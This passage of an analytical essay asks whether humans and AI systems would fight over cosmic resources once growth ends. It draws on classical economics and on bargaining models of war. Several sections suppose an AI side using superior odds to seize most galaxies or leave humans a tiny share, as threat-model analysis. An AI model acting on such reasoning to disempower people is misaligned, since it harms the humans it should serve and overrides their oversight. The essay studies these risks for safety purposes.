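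Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the leading edge, and Hanson doesn't expect it to be much better than the edge. The people there are descendants of racers and, in the model, have kept their ancestors' values. They hurry to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks almost untouched. The racers use whatever supports fast growth, and leave most starlight and the bulk of most stars alone because collecting them takes too long. Much of the waste in Hanson's model therefore consists of resources left unused, which slower colonists could use later. He says this possibility is perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis.

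The result also depends on nobody being able to coordinate. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants behave on such a frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. In 1998, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked him whether the pressure to race would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors fairly undisturbed. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay undisturbed for long, but said that someone would have to build a model to find out.

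### How much would a race waste?

Hanson's racers become extreme because many generations of colonies compete one after another. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) considers a race with far fewer generations, in which a civilization sends probes directly to distant galaxies. Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system, converted entirely to energy and probes, could send more than 5,000 tonnes to each of 10²² stars at about 96% of the speed of light. That mass is a tiny fraction of what the probes would reach, so he concludes that settlement need not waste much of the endowment.

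Dust, radiation and the need to brake on arrival all limit how fast a probe can usefully go, so using more resources eventually brings almost no benefit. The exception is a contest between rivals who have both reached the limit. Each can still launch more probes in the hope that one will win by chance, and in principle this could use up any amount of material.

A colonist who cares about more than speed could also race first and turn to other goals later. Suppose the instructions for those later goals slowed a probe by one part in a billion. After ten billion light-years, it would be only ten light-years behind a rival without them. The faster type would eventually get nearly everything in an endless universe, but a finite universe would run out before its lead grew that large. This is probably the best reason to doubt that cosmic resources would go to racers who want nothing else, though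 it assumes that the slower colonists keep their original goals for billions of years.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing settled space, says that it is unclear how much racing would waste, but that in the worst case it could use up much of the value of the endowment and favour "locust" values, those of groups that want only to acquire and consume. The parties might avoid some of this if they agreed on rules against racing before they set out.

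Sandberg's analysis of who would win is more troubling. In it, if two groups start at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one takes everything. It sends the same probes to the same places as the poorer group and uses its extra resources to make its own faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one can see this and respond.

So the weaker group has to rely on surprise or on a rival's mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, the stronger group travels directly to a destination 200 light-years away and takes 240 years. The weaker group's probes would take 361 years to get there directly, but only 214 if the group first gathers resources from nearby stars. It has to spend between 7 and 40 years gathering. However, a competent stronger group would use the same strategy.

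Timing causes a similar problem. Over a billion light-years, a probe that is faster by one billionth of the speed of light can leave about a year later and still arrive at the same time. Both groups might therefore wait until neither can build a better probe, and then the richer one wins. This gives the poorer one a reason to launch early and in secret. Sandberg doesn't discuss humans and AI systems as the two groups, but if one of them had far more resources than the other at launch, the weaker one would stand to lose the open universe too, and could not rely on it as an outlet.

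### A frontier that most people can't reach

To the extent that the American frontier helped discontented people, it did so because they could get there. A cosmic frontier soon moves out of reach. Sandberg points out that the average point in a sphere is three-quarters of the way from the centre to the surface, so in an evenly settled region with a radius of one billion light-years, the average inhabitant is 250 million light-years from the edge. Suppose the edge moves outward at half the speed of light and dissidents set off after it at 60% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, they need 2.5 billion years to catch up. They never catch up if the edge already moves as fast as any ship can.

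For everyone behind the leading edge, then, the frontier closes almost as soon as it passes. New territory still adds to the total, at the declining rate of 3/t, but it belongs to distant strangers. Even Shannon's critics, who thought that the West helped workers who never went there, relied on a labour market that connected those workers to the West. Nothing comparable would connect a crowded star system to an empty galaxy a hundred million light-years away.

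Cosmic expansion has one large moral advantage, which is that it displaces no one unless the territory is already inhabited. Conquest might also gain an invader little. Sandberg assumes that settled territory is safe because owners who can convert matter into energy could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a loss. This would deter only invaders who want resources. If other civilizations are also expanding, the frontier ends where their territory meets ours, possibly long before the limit set by physics.

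Without such neighbours, a spacefaring civilization could predict when its frontier would close. It could calculate the last moment at which a ship could leave for any particular galaxy and still reach it, so people would know from the start that late claims would fail. Turner's audience, by contrast, learned from a census that their frontier had already closed. Americans in the 1850s had more similar foresight about the territories, and they fought over land that most of them would never see because it would decide who held power later.

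A cosmic frontier may therefore be most dangerous when it opens. If the fastest probes determine ownership and nobody can overtake them, the launches decide most of the division, even though the last probes won't arrive for a hundred billion years. Humans and AI systems would then have their worst quarrel over shares before the first ships left, while nearly everything was still unclaimed. This reasoning goes beyond anything Sandberg or Hanson claims.

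## Is an economy without growth peaceful or quarrelsome?

Whatever happens when the frontier opens, a spacefaring civilization would spend most of its later history in an economy that hardly grows. Classical economists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries called this the stationary state, in which output and capital no longer grow, and generally expected every country to reach it. They disagreed, as economists still do, about how bad life in it would be. The classical economists wrote little about war in such an economy, but a great deal about how output would be divided once it stopped growing.

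### Smith on employers and workers

Adam Smith thought wages depend on how fast a country is getting richer, rather than on how rich it already is. In the first book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he compared England with its North American colonies, which were poorer but growing much faster. A common labourer earned two shillings a day in New York and one and a half in London, even though food was cheaper in America.

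Smith attributed the difference to bargaining power. Employers are few, can live on their savings for a year or two, and tacitly agree to keep wages down. Few workers could last a month without pay, so when they band together they are desperate, sometimes violent, and usually lose. In a growing economy, however, employers run short of workers and outbid each other for them. On this account, growth prevents a fight over shares because workers get higher wages without having to organize.

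Adam Smith argued that once growth stops, employers no longer need to compete for workers, and the number of labourers rises until wages barely support a family. His example was China, which he thought had been rich and stationary for centuries while its poor lived worse than any in Europe. He called the stationary state "dull" and the declining state "melancholy". In a shrinking economy, he wrote, people from the higher classes compete for the lowest jobs, and those who find none starve, beg or turn to crime. His example was Bengal, where he wrote that hundreds of thousands of people were dying of hunger in a single year.

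Smith relied on travellers' reports, and China, whose population roughly doubled during his century, was a poor example of a stationary economy. He did distinguish stagnation from decline, though, and expected serious disorder only from decline. In his account, the Chinese poor are wretched but not rebellious. But a stationary economy might be quiet only because the weaker side knows it would lose a fight.

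### Where Ricardo's surplus goes

David Ricardo's chapter *On Profits* (1817) explains why growth would end. Suppose ten men on the best land grow 180 quarters of wheat (a quarter is eight bushels). Rents rise as farming spreads to worse land, as in the example of the ten sacks of grain. Wheat also becomes more expensive, because ten men grow less on the worse land. Bread then costs more, so farmers have to pay higher money wages, and their profits fall. The table shows how the three groups divide the 180 quarters from the best land.

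| Crop from the worst land in use | Landlord | Farmer | Ten workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 quarters | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 160 quarters | 20 | 103.4 | 56.6 |
| 140 quarters | 40 | 86.7 | 53.3 |
| 36 quarters | 144 | 0 | 36 |

In the last row the landlord takes 80% of the crop and the farmer earns nothing. Ricardo thought investment would stop long before then, because nobody invests without hope of a return. He chose the numbers only to illustrate the principle.

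The workers end up no worse off. Wheat now costs five times as much, so their 36 quarters still buy what the original 60 did, which is 3 quarters of wheat and £12 of other goods for each man. The farmer, whose investment made the economy grow, loses everything to the landowner. A stationary state of this kind would therefore set those who own the scarce resource against those who use it, even if nobody went hungry.

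Ricardo expected better machinery and farming methods to delay this outcome. They have done so for two centuries, but they could not keep doing so after technological maturity.

### Mill's terms

John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), agreed that growth had to end but thought the stationary state would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition". Smith had thought growth spared people from fighting over shares, but Mill thought a growing economy was itself a fight, in which people trampled and elbowed each other to get ahead. He wrote that the best state would be one in which nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody fears being pushed down by other people's ambition.

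One of Mill's two conditions was that people limit their numbers. Otherwise the poorest would sink to the lowest standard of living they would tolerate, whether or not the economy was growing. Mill thought this restraint might even be easier without growth, because everyone could see that a new worker could get a job only by replacing an old one.

The other condition was a better distribution of property. Mill wanted laws that favoured equality but let people keep what they had earned, and he suggested a cap on how much anyone could receive by gift or inheritance. Large fortunes would then last only for the lifetime of the person who made them. He warned that levelling could bring down the rich but could not permanently raise the poor unless population was also under control.

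Two parts of this plan would not work at saturation, though Mill had no reason to consider that case. He expected invention to continue and to shorten the working day, so people in his stationary state could keep gaining leisure. At technological maturity, those gains would also end. And his cap on inheritance would not affect owners who never die, which might include AI systems.

Mill also conceded that a country should not fall far behind its neighbours in wealth, to protect its independence. This is a large concession, because if two rivals each fear falling behind, neither can safely be content with what it has, even if it has little interest in more wealth for its own sake.

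### Keynes and the post-growth economists

John Maynard Keynes was more optimistic in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and that the struggle for subsistence might then be over. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people can satisfy only by being above their neighbours. He thought absolute needs might soon be met and admitted that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", but he based his conclusion on the absolute ones.

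Keynes also assumed "no important wars and no important increase in population", so his essay can't be used as evidence that abundance brings peace. He worried about boredom. He thought the idle rich of his day had mostly failed to find anything worth doing, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown" when everyone else joined them. He expected some people to go on chasing wealth blindly, and everyone else to tolerate them but no longer admire them. It is much easier to tolerate such people while wealth can still grow.

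Rich countries have become about as wealthy as Keynes predicted, but the fifteen-hour working week he also expected has not come about. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012) attributes this to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains since the 1980s. That can only be part of the explanation, because an ordinary worker in a rich country earns several times what a worker earned in 1930 and still works full time. People's wants have presumably grown as well.

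From the 1970s the American economist Herman Daly turned Mill's chapter into a programme, which he called steady-state economics. He wanted a constant population and a constant stock of goods, maintained with as little material and energy as possible. Parents would need tradable birth licences. The government would auction a fixed quantity of rights to extract resources, and the law would set a minimum income and limits on income and wealth. Daly relied on these rules for much of what Mill had hoped prudence would achieve.

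Daly's successors have begun to apply these ideas to AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that an AI system built in an economy devoted to endless growth could learn to pursue growth itself and treat people as raw material. They recommend "satisficing", or meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They also favour caps on resource use, income and wealth.

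A system that really wanted only enough of everything would have much less reason to fight over galaxies. But O'Neill and colleagues don't test whether economies without growth are more peaceful. Their lower-risk economy already has strong policies against inequality and no arms race between companies, so the absence of growth may contribute little to its safety. A resource cap also doesn't settle who may use the resources it allows. Daly's auction would settle this only for people who accept that the bidders got their money fairly.

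### Thurow's losers

Lester Thurow, an economist at MIT, published *The Zero-Sum Society* in 1980, after a decade of expensive oil and slow growth in the United States. He argued that the country had workable solutions to its economic problems, but each would make some group much worse off, and the losers were usually strong enough to block it. Letting oil prices rise, for example, would save energy but also transfer a lot of money from drivers to oil companies. Thurow thought deliberately ending growth would make matters worse, because more people were looking for work every year, and newcomers could then gain only at the expense of workers who already had jobs.

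Thurow was describing deadlock rather than civil war, and he overestimated how well losers can defend themselves. Within a few years the federal government had lifted controls on oil prices, and the central bank had brought down inflation through a deep recession. Many people lost heavily and failed to prevent it. But his point about politics doesn't depend on that decade. When the economy grows, a government can use part of the new wealth to compensate the losers from a reform. Without growth, it has to take the compensation from other people, who then lose too.

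### Goods that can't be abundant

Fred Hirsch explained in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) why people still have something to compete for even when they are very wealthy. The value of what he called positional goods depends on other people having less of them. A degree helps someone get a good job only while other applicants lack one, and a quiet beach gets crowded when everyone can afford to go there.

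Suppose 100 families all want one of ten houses beside a lake, and the houses go to the highest bidders. If every family becomes ten times as rich, their bids rise tenfold and the same ten families get the houses. Food and clothing also become easy to afford, so families can spend a larger share of their income on bidding. Hirsch therefore thought that growth intensified positional competition and would disappoint people who expected it to bring them what the rich already had.

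Rivals who each want more than the other would be in conflict with or without growth, and extra galaxies wouldn't settle it. The conflict might become a little milder without growth, if they had less new wealth to spend on outdoing each other. But waste would matter more, because nobody can replace what they use once all reachable galaxies are taken. If two rivals each use up ten galaxies trying to overtake the other, they can end up level, with twenty fewer galaxies between them.

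Military power is also positional, because a party's safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals. AI systems might not care about lakeside houses or social rank, but they could still want more resources than their neighbours if they thought those neighbours might attack. Hirsch didn't apply his idea to AI, but military rivalry is probably where it matters most for a division of the cosmos.

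### Piketty's formula

The French economist Thomas Piketty gave a different reason to worry in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). He argued that slow growth makes old wealth more important compared with new income. Let $W$ be a country's wealth and $Y$ its yearly income after replacing worn-out capital. If people save a fraction $s$ of this income, wealth rises by $sY$ a year. The ratio of wealth to income, $\beta$, settles down only when wealth grows at the same rate $g$ as income, so that $sY = gW$. Therefore

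$$\beta = \frac{W}{Y} = \frac{s}{g}$$

If people save 10% of their income, wealth equals 3.3 years' income at 3% growth and 10 years' income at 1%. As growth approaches zero, the ratio of wealth to income rises without limit.

The owners of wealth also receive a larger share of income, since their share is the rate of return multiplied by $\beta$, the ratio of wealth to income. With a constant return of 5%, their share would rise from 17% to 50% as growth fell from 3% to 1%. Because ownership is usually more unequal than pay, this would tend to increase inequality. Piketty and Zucman find that wealth in rich countries rose from two or three years' income in 1970 to four to six years' income in 2010. They attribute this partly to slower growth and partly to a recovery in asset prices.

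Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, object that people wouldn't keep saving 10% of income after growth had stopped. The formula uses the net saving rate, which counts additions to wealth but not repairs and replacements. In an economy that stays in balance at a constant size, wealth doesn't increase, so net saving has to be zero. Someone with a steady wage and a steady return on savings can spend all of both without reducing those savings.

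Krusell and Smith assume instead that people invest a constant fraction of total output, replacements included. If this gross saving rate is $\hat s$ and capital wears out at rate $\delta$, the ratio becomes

$$\beta = \frac{\hat s}{g + \delta(1-\hat s)}$$

With $\hat s$ at 26% and $\delta$ at 5%, it rises much more slowly as growth falls:

| Growth | Piketty's formula, 10% net saving | Krusell and Smith's formula | Net saving rate in their case |
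|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 11.6% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5% |
| 0 | no limit | 7.0 | 0 |

The economist Brad DeLong complained in Equitable Growth's *Department of "Huh?!"* that Krusell and Smith had assumed capital wears out at 10% a year, which he thought far too fast. James Hamilton replied in Econbrowser's *Educating Brad DeLong* (2014) that their objection to a constant net saving rate holds at any positive rate of depreciation, because a country without growth would eventually have to spend its entire output on capital. Hamilton is right, but the depreciation rate affects how much the ratio of capital to net income rises when growth ends. With 26% gross saving, a fall in growth from 3% to zero raises the ratio from 2.5 to 3.5 if capital wears out at 10% a year, and from 5.8 to 17.6 if it wears out at 2%.

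American data favour Krusell and Smith. Since 1950, net saving has been lower in decades of slower growth, and it was close to zero by the time they wrote. Madsen, Minniti and Venturini (2018), in *Assessing Piketty's Second Law of Capitalism*, find some support for Piketty in data on rich countries from 1870 to 2010, where the wealth ratio rose and fell with $s/g$, though less than proportionally. They also cite research that traces most of the ratio's recent increase to house prices, which suggests that Ricardo's account of landlords may explain the increase better than saving does.

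Both formulas assume that savers can build new capital, so neither describes saturation itself, when savers could only buy out other owners. Suppose an owner earns 5% a year on its holdings, spends a fifth of that and uses the rest to buy more, so its holdings grow by 4% a year. Its share stays the same if the economy also grows by 4%, but doubles in about 18 years if the economy doesn't grow.

In a survey of models of inherited wealth, Piketty and Zucman conclude that wealth generally becomes more concentrated as the gap between the rate of return and the growth rate widens. Krusell and Smith reply that the rate of return tends to fall when growth does. In their simulation, the richest 1% held 21% of wealth both with annual growth of nearly 3% and with no growth. The households in their model differ in patience, but each household's patience changes at random. If AI systems were permanently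 more patient than humans, they might keep buying assets until they owned nearly everything, without breaking any agreement.

### A division made before growth stops

Smith and Mill both thought that wages would fall to subsistence if the population kept growing in a stationary state. Smith assumed it would keep growing, but Mill thought people could prevent this. Mill has been right so far in rich countries, where most parents chose smaller families without being legally required to. If minds could copy themselves, their population would grow and push wages down to subsistence, as Smith expected, unless something limited the copying.

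Keynes and Hirsch can both be right about wants, because Keynes was discussing goods that everyone can have, such as food, while Hirsch was discussing goods that only some people can have, such as first place. A society can ease the competition for rank by offering many kinds of rank, since a chess champion doesn't prevent anyone else from being the best cellist. This doesn't work for military strength, which a party has to care about for as long as its neighbours do.

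The optimists also put a fair distribution in place before growth ends or as it ends. The order matters because growth can make up for a smaller share. Suppose one party holds 90% of everything and agrees to let its share fall to 80%. The total would have to grow by 12.5% to make up for the loss, which takes four years at 3% a year and 39 years at 0.3%. Without growth, the richer party has to give up a ninth of what it owns, and Thurow would expect it to refuse.

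An unequal division can also be peaceful if somebody enforces it. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is one of the closest historical examples, although its output did grow slowly. The population stayed near 30 million from the 1720s to the 1840s, and the country went more than two centuries without a major civil war. The shoguns kept most people in the rank they were born into and held the families of regional lords as hostages in the capital. Peasants protested thousands of times without overthrowing the shogunate. In the 1850s foreign warships exposed how weak it had become, and civil war broke out in 1868.

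## Would humans and AI have more reason to fight once growth has ended?

The shoguns kept the peace because for two centuries nobody in Japan could challenge them. Humans and AI systems may have nobody above them to enforce a division of resources. Each side would then compare what a deal offers with what it could expect from a war, and the end of growth matters to the extent that it changes this comparison.

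### The price of a war

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that two rational sides should nearly always be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. His example is a dispute over $100. Either side can refuse to bargain and go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists because war would waste $40 that the two sides could have shared.

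Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the stakes finely. The second assumption seems reasonable when the stakes are billions of galaxies. Under these assumptions, rational parties can still go to war for essentially two reasons. They may disagree about who would win, because each knows things about its own strength that it has a motive to hide or exaggerate. Or they may see a good deal but not trust each other to keep it. Whether anyone could enforce a deal across galaxies is a separate problem.

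The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the model to humans and AI systems of roughly equal power, and treats war as destroying a fraction of whatever the two sides are dividing. Let $T$ be the total after peace, $W$ the total after war, and $p$ the AI side's chance of winning. The AI side expects $pW$ from a war, so the largest human share it would rather concede than fight over is

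$$x_{\max} = 1 - p\,\frac{W}{T}$$

Humans would refuse any share below $(1-p)\,W/T$. The gap between the two limits is $1 - W/T$, the fraction that war destroys.

Now suppose that the AI side would win with probability 0.99, and that this never changes.

| Effect of a war | $W/T$ | Least humans would accept | Most the AI side would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys 2% of a fixed stock | 0.98 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
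| Destroys 20% of a fixed stock | 0.80 | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| Halves a growing total | 0.50 | 0.5% | 50.5% |

A war can cause the loss in the last row without much physical destruction if it stops growth. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so a war that stopped growth for that long would leave half as much as peace would, even if every building survived. The weaker side is then safe because war would leave so much less to divide, and its chance of winning hardly matters. If the AI side's chance of winning rose to 99.9%, the most it would concede would fall from 3.0% to 2.1% in the first row, but only from 50.5% to 50.05% in the last.

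These are upper limits, though, and the model doesn't imply that humans would reach them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, stresses that bargaining guarantees a party only what it would get if bargaining failed, which can be less than it had before the other party came along. In the table, this minimum falls as war becomes more destructive. If the two sides split the gains from peace evenly, humans would get 2% in the first row and 25.5% in the last. But a sufficiently tough AI negotiator could hold them to about 0.5% in the last row and still reach a peaceful deal.

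### Room for error

In Fearon's model, even a narrow bargaining range is enough to prevent war, so a smaller range isn't in itself a reason to fight. It becomes dangerous when the sides disagree about their odds of winning. Some deal exists as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to less than $T/W$. If war would destroy 2% of the total, this limit is about 1.02. If an AI side then gives itself a 99% chance and humans give themselves 4%, the estimates add up to 1.03, and no division will satisfy both. If war would halve the total, the limit is 2, and even two sides certain of victory would gain nothing by fighting.

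Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of military victory, there are no earlier wars between the two to learn from, and they may read the same evidence differently. Humans may also assume that AI systems will stay docile, and so never seriously consider bargaining with them. When growth is at stake, the two sides can make quite large mistakes of this kind and still have reason to keep the peace, but without growth even small mistakes could lead to war.

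Holding relative power constant is a big simplification, however, and it makes growth look more favorable to peace than it is. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even when a bargaining range exists, because the rising side can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger. Goldstein expects such shifts between humans and AI systems, since AI improves with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may come to improve itself. Humans could then be tempted to fight while they still have a chance. This temptation should mostly disappear at technological maturity, when there are no breakthroughs left to make. Neither Powell nor Goldstein makes this argument, but Goldstein does recommend capping improvements in AI to reduce the danger. So growth gives both sides more to lose from war, but while the economy is growing, one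 side is also likely to be overtaking the other.

### A limit that both sides can see

The 50% figure is also weak because it holds only if the growth a war prevents is lost for good. A civilization that loses 23 years, or 23,000, can still settle nearly the same galaxies. On Ord's figures, even a war that delayed expansion by a million years would reduce the endowment by only 0.02%. The AI side would then concede at most 1.02%, and humans would accept anything above 1.00%, which leaves almost nothing to bargain over.

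This holds for patient parties, who value a galaxy in a billion years as much as a galaxy now. Whether the economy is stagnant or doubling every year makes little difference to them, because they care about the final division, and growth only determines how soon they reach it. The contest between them therefore becomes nearly zero-sum as soon as both sides foresee the limit, which is long before saturation and could be before the first ship leaves.

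Nesov uses similar arithmetic for a different purpose in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He argues that humanity could put off building superintelligence for a thousand years, since the delay would matter very little compared with the risk of ending up with a tiny share. By the same reasoning, a thousand-year delay caused by a war would also matter very little compared with the share at stake.

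Impatience restores some of the protection. If the AI side values each year's resources 1% less than the previous year's, a century's delay cuts the value of the endowment by 63%, and the AI side would concede up to 63% of the endowment to avoid the delay. Most people are at least this impatient, but an AI system might not be, so it would be risky for humans to count on its impatience.

The risk of lasting destruction also protects the weaker side, even against a patient opponent. While everyone still lives in one solar system, a war could kill both sides or leave survivors who never expand. If there were a 50% chance of this, $W/T$ would be a half and the limit would return to about 50%. But this protection depends on everything being in one place, so it would fade once settlements had spread too far for any war to reach them all. That could happen while most of the endowment was still unclaimed.

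After that, the weaker side's ability to do damage looks small. Fearon points out that losses from war matter only relative to what victory would bring. Mohseni makes this central to the case of AI, arguing that once an AI system needs nothing from humans and doesn't care about them, what it will concede depends entirely on the damage they can do, as a fraction of what it could otherwise produce. Wrecking the solar system would destroy about one star in 2 × 10²¹. Even the 2% in the table comes to 400 million galaxies, and it is hard to see how humans could threaten that much damage from here.

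If humans already held a share of the galaxies, they could try to deter an attack by threatening to destroy it. Sandberg assumes that owners could destroy their resources rather than surrender them. If humans held 3% of the galaxies and would certainly do this, an AI side that attacked would gain nothing, however good its chances of winning. The same reasoning would protect a share of 1% or 40%. This argument extends Sandberg's point, and it works only if the AI side believes the threat, which it might doubt because carrying it out would ruin the humans too. It also doesn't protect humans before the galaxies have owners, because they would have nothing to destroy.

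### Drexler's thousandfold gain

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the prospect of vast new resources can make rivals less greedy, even though dividing those resources is still zero-sum. He assumes that returns diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of a party's holdings is worth the same. A party that expects cooperation to multiply its holdings a thousandfold has a lot to lose if cooperation fails, and raising its share from 50% to 90% would add comparatively little. If total resources would grow by only 50%, the motive to grab a larger share stays strong.

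Suppose two sides each hold half of today's resources. Each can accept half of the future total or try to seize 90% of it, and an aggressor that fails is left with what it has today. The table shows how likely success would have to be for the attempt to be worthwhile. The last row uses figures from Murphy and Ord for today's energy use and the starlight of the affectable universe.

| Growth in total resources | Chance of success needed to justify the attempt |
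|---|---|
| None | Any chance at all |
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| 1,000 times | 92% |
| About 3 × 10³³ times | 99.2% |

With the whole cosmic endowment still ahead, even an AI side with a 99% chance of winning a fight would narrowly prefer to share equally. This is because diminishing returns make half the universe nearly as good as all of it when the alternative is to stay at today's level. Patient parties with linear preferences would have almost nothing to bargain over in the same situation.

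Once expansion stops, the top row applies, and the reward for cooperating is gone. An aggressor would still have some reason for caution if it stood to lose half of what it held in a failed attempt. It would then want at least a 54% chance of success, because on a logarithmic scale halving its share hurts more than going from 50% to 90% helps. That is far below 99.2%, so a side that expected to win 99% of the time would attack.

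Drexler acknowledges the assumption behind this. A logarithmic scale gives equal value to a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year and one from $100 million to $200 million, although most people would want the first much more. He concludes that perspective matters, and that his argument requires the parties to make what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion, from where they stand today. Once the parties each own half the universe, they no longer see the expansion as a prize they could lose, and going from 50% to 90% looks as attractive to them as it would to two poor rivals today. Drexler's argument therefore supports reaching a deal early but gives the parties little reason to keep it billions of years later.

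He lists other things that reduce conflict, some of which survive the end of growth. Everyone can use the same theorem or listen to the same music, so information doesn't run short at saturation. Some wants can be fully satisfied, though he concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He says that good defences could make it safe for one party to own much more than another. That would help a great deal if true, but he leaves the argument for another occasion.

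### Having enough and wanting more

A logarithmic scale lies between two simpler cases. A party has satiable preferences if a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost completely. It has linear preferences if it values each further unit as much as the last. For example, suppose there are 100 galaxies and no growth, and the AI side would have a 99% chance of winning a war that destroys nothing. Suppose also that the first galaxy meets 99% of a satiable party's wants, the second meets 99% of the remaining wants, and so on.

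| AI side's preferences | Human preferences | Least humans would accept | Most the AI side would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 1 galaxy | 1 galaxy |
| Linear | Satiable | 0.002 galaxies | 1 galaxy |
| Satiable | Linear | 1 galaxy | 99 galaxies |
| Satiable | Satiable | 0.002 galaxies | 99 galaxies |

An AI side with linear preferences would win 99 of the 100 galaxies on average by fighting, so it won't settle for fewer. A satiable AI side gets 99% of all it could want from a single galaxy. War would give it a 99% chance of everything it wants and a 1% chance of nothing, which is no better, so it could keep one galaxy and let humans have the other 99. Satiable preferences protect humans more than any growth rate in the earlier examples did, and they still do after growth has ended.

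Satiable preferences on the human side also make peace easier, because humans who want little will accept very little rather than fight. In this example they would settle for 0.002 galaxies, or about 200 million stars. But an AI side that knew this would have no reason to offer more.

Real parties may well have both kinds of preference. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that very rich people would soon satisfy their ordinary wants, so any linear preferences they had would determine how they spent the rest. It also predicts that people who want only a limited amount would trade most of their resources to people who always want more, so owners with linear preferences would control most of the universe.

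An AI system that mostly wanted security and a comfortable galaxy, with a slight linear wish for more, would still avoid any war that put the comfortable galaxy at risk. But if it could fight over distant galaxies from a base that nobody could attack, its main wants would be safe whether it won or lost. Only the linear wish would then affect its decision, and the system would behave like the one in the top row. Whether an AI system would fight therefore depends partly on how easily it is satisfied and partly on whether the war would endanger what satisfies it.

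### How cheap are humans to satisfy?

Many people who are fairly optimistic about AI argue that keeping humans alive would take almost no resources. One participant in the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* says that even a moderately advanced civilization could do this with far less than a trillionth of its resources and less than one chance in a billion of serious trouble from humanity. He argues that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would therefore decide whether humans survive. On the figures used so far, a trillionth of the affectable universe is about two billion stars, which is plenty for everyone alive today.

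Mohseni agrees that growth makes humans cheap but replies that cheapness gives an uncaring AI no reason to pay. Every unit it leaves to them is a unit it could have used. He works out how much it would have to care. Let $\alpha$ be the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 for none to 1 for caring about nothing else. If it no longer needs humans, it will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

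$$\alpha \ge \frac{\kappa x}{\kappa x + b}$$

where $\kappa$ is what the AI could produce with all the resources, $x$ is the share humans need, and $b$ is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in Mohseni's units. If $\kappa x$ is 1, the weight must be at least 0.61. If $\kappa x$ is 100, it must be at least 0.994. The numbers depend on the units, but the formula shows what the dispute is about. If technology reduces the share humans need as fast as it increases what the AI can do with resources, $\kappa x$ stays constant and a moderate amount of care is enough. If the AI's uses for resources grow faster, it has to care about humans almost to the exclusion of its own goal. Mohseni thinks human needs can shrink only so far, because people require land, food and energy. He also shows that humans who want to be able to correct the AI, and not just to consume, need some care from it even if its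 goals are satiable.

This test is demanding for the AI but modest for humans, who ask only for what they had before. Humans might want much more, because energy can extend their lives. The Sun gives off roughly 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime. A digital mind running on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses, could live on that for some 10³⁵ years, and a thousand suns would let it live a thousand times as long. People may value each additional mansion less, but it is not obvious that they would value each additional year of life less. If they don't, human wants are also nearly linear in resources, and people with a small share would die sooner than they would with a larger one.

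The number of years rises in proportion to the energy, but it is less clear that people value the years in proportion. Someone with linear preferences over years would give up a guaranteed 10³⁵ years for a coin toss between three times as many and death tomorrow. Most people would probably refuse, which suggests that they care more about having a very long life than about how long it is. The argument is stronger for people who want as many happy lives as possible to exist, since twice the energy supports twice as many lives.

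Nesov accepts much of the optimists' premise but takes the loss more seriously than they do. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he expects AI systems that care slightly about humanity to keep it alive and well, because with such advanced technology a good life requires little beyond the raw matter and energy. But he warns that humanity's share of resources would be too small for any human to ever match the strongest AI systems, since a given amount of matter can support only so much computation. In the very distant future, when everyone's resources are running out, those with a small share would also have to shrink or stop much sooner than those with larger shares.

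Readers of the essay doubted that even the sliver was safe. One commenter compared it to asking a billionaire for a couple of dollars, which most people who would like the money don't get even though the sum means nothing to him. Nesov answered that humanity as a whole is much more conspicuous than any one person asking for money. Another commenter thought the balance very delicate, since AI systems would let humans die out if they valued them slightly less and would share real power if they valued them slightly more. This seems right if the AI side's preferences are linear. If they are satiable, there is a wide range in which the AI side has no use for most of the endowment and could give humans a great deal without losing anything it values much.

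### Gains without new galaxies

If the parties want different things done with their galaxies, trade can benefit both. Forethought describes two owners with a galaxy each, one who values pleasure and one who values freedom. Each could adjust the society in its own galaxy to suit the other's values while giving up little of what it values itself. In such an exchange, called moral trade, each party does more for the other's values. If both owners have linear preferences, the trade can at most double what each gets, because the best result for each owner is that both galaxies are as valuable to it as its ideal galaxy. Patient and impatient owners could also gain by trading resources now for resources later.

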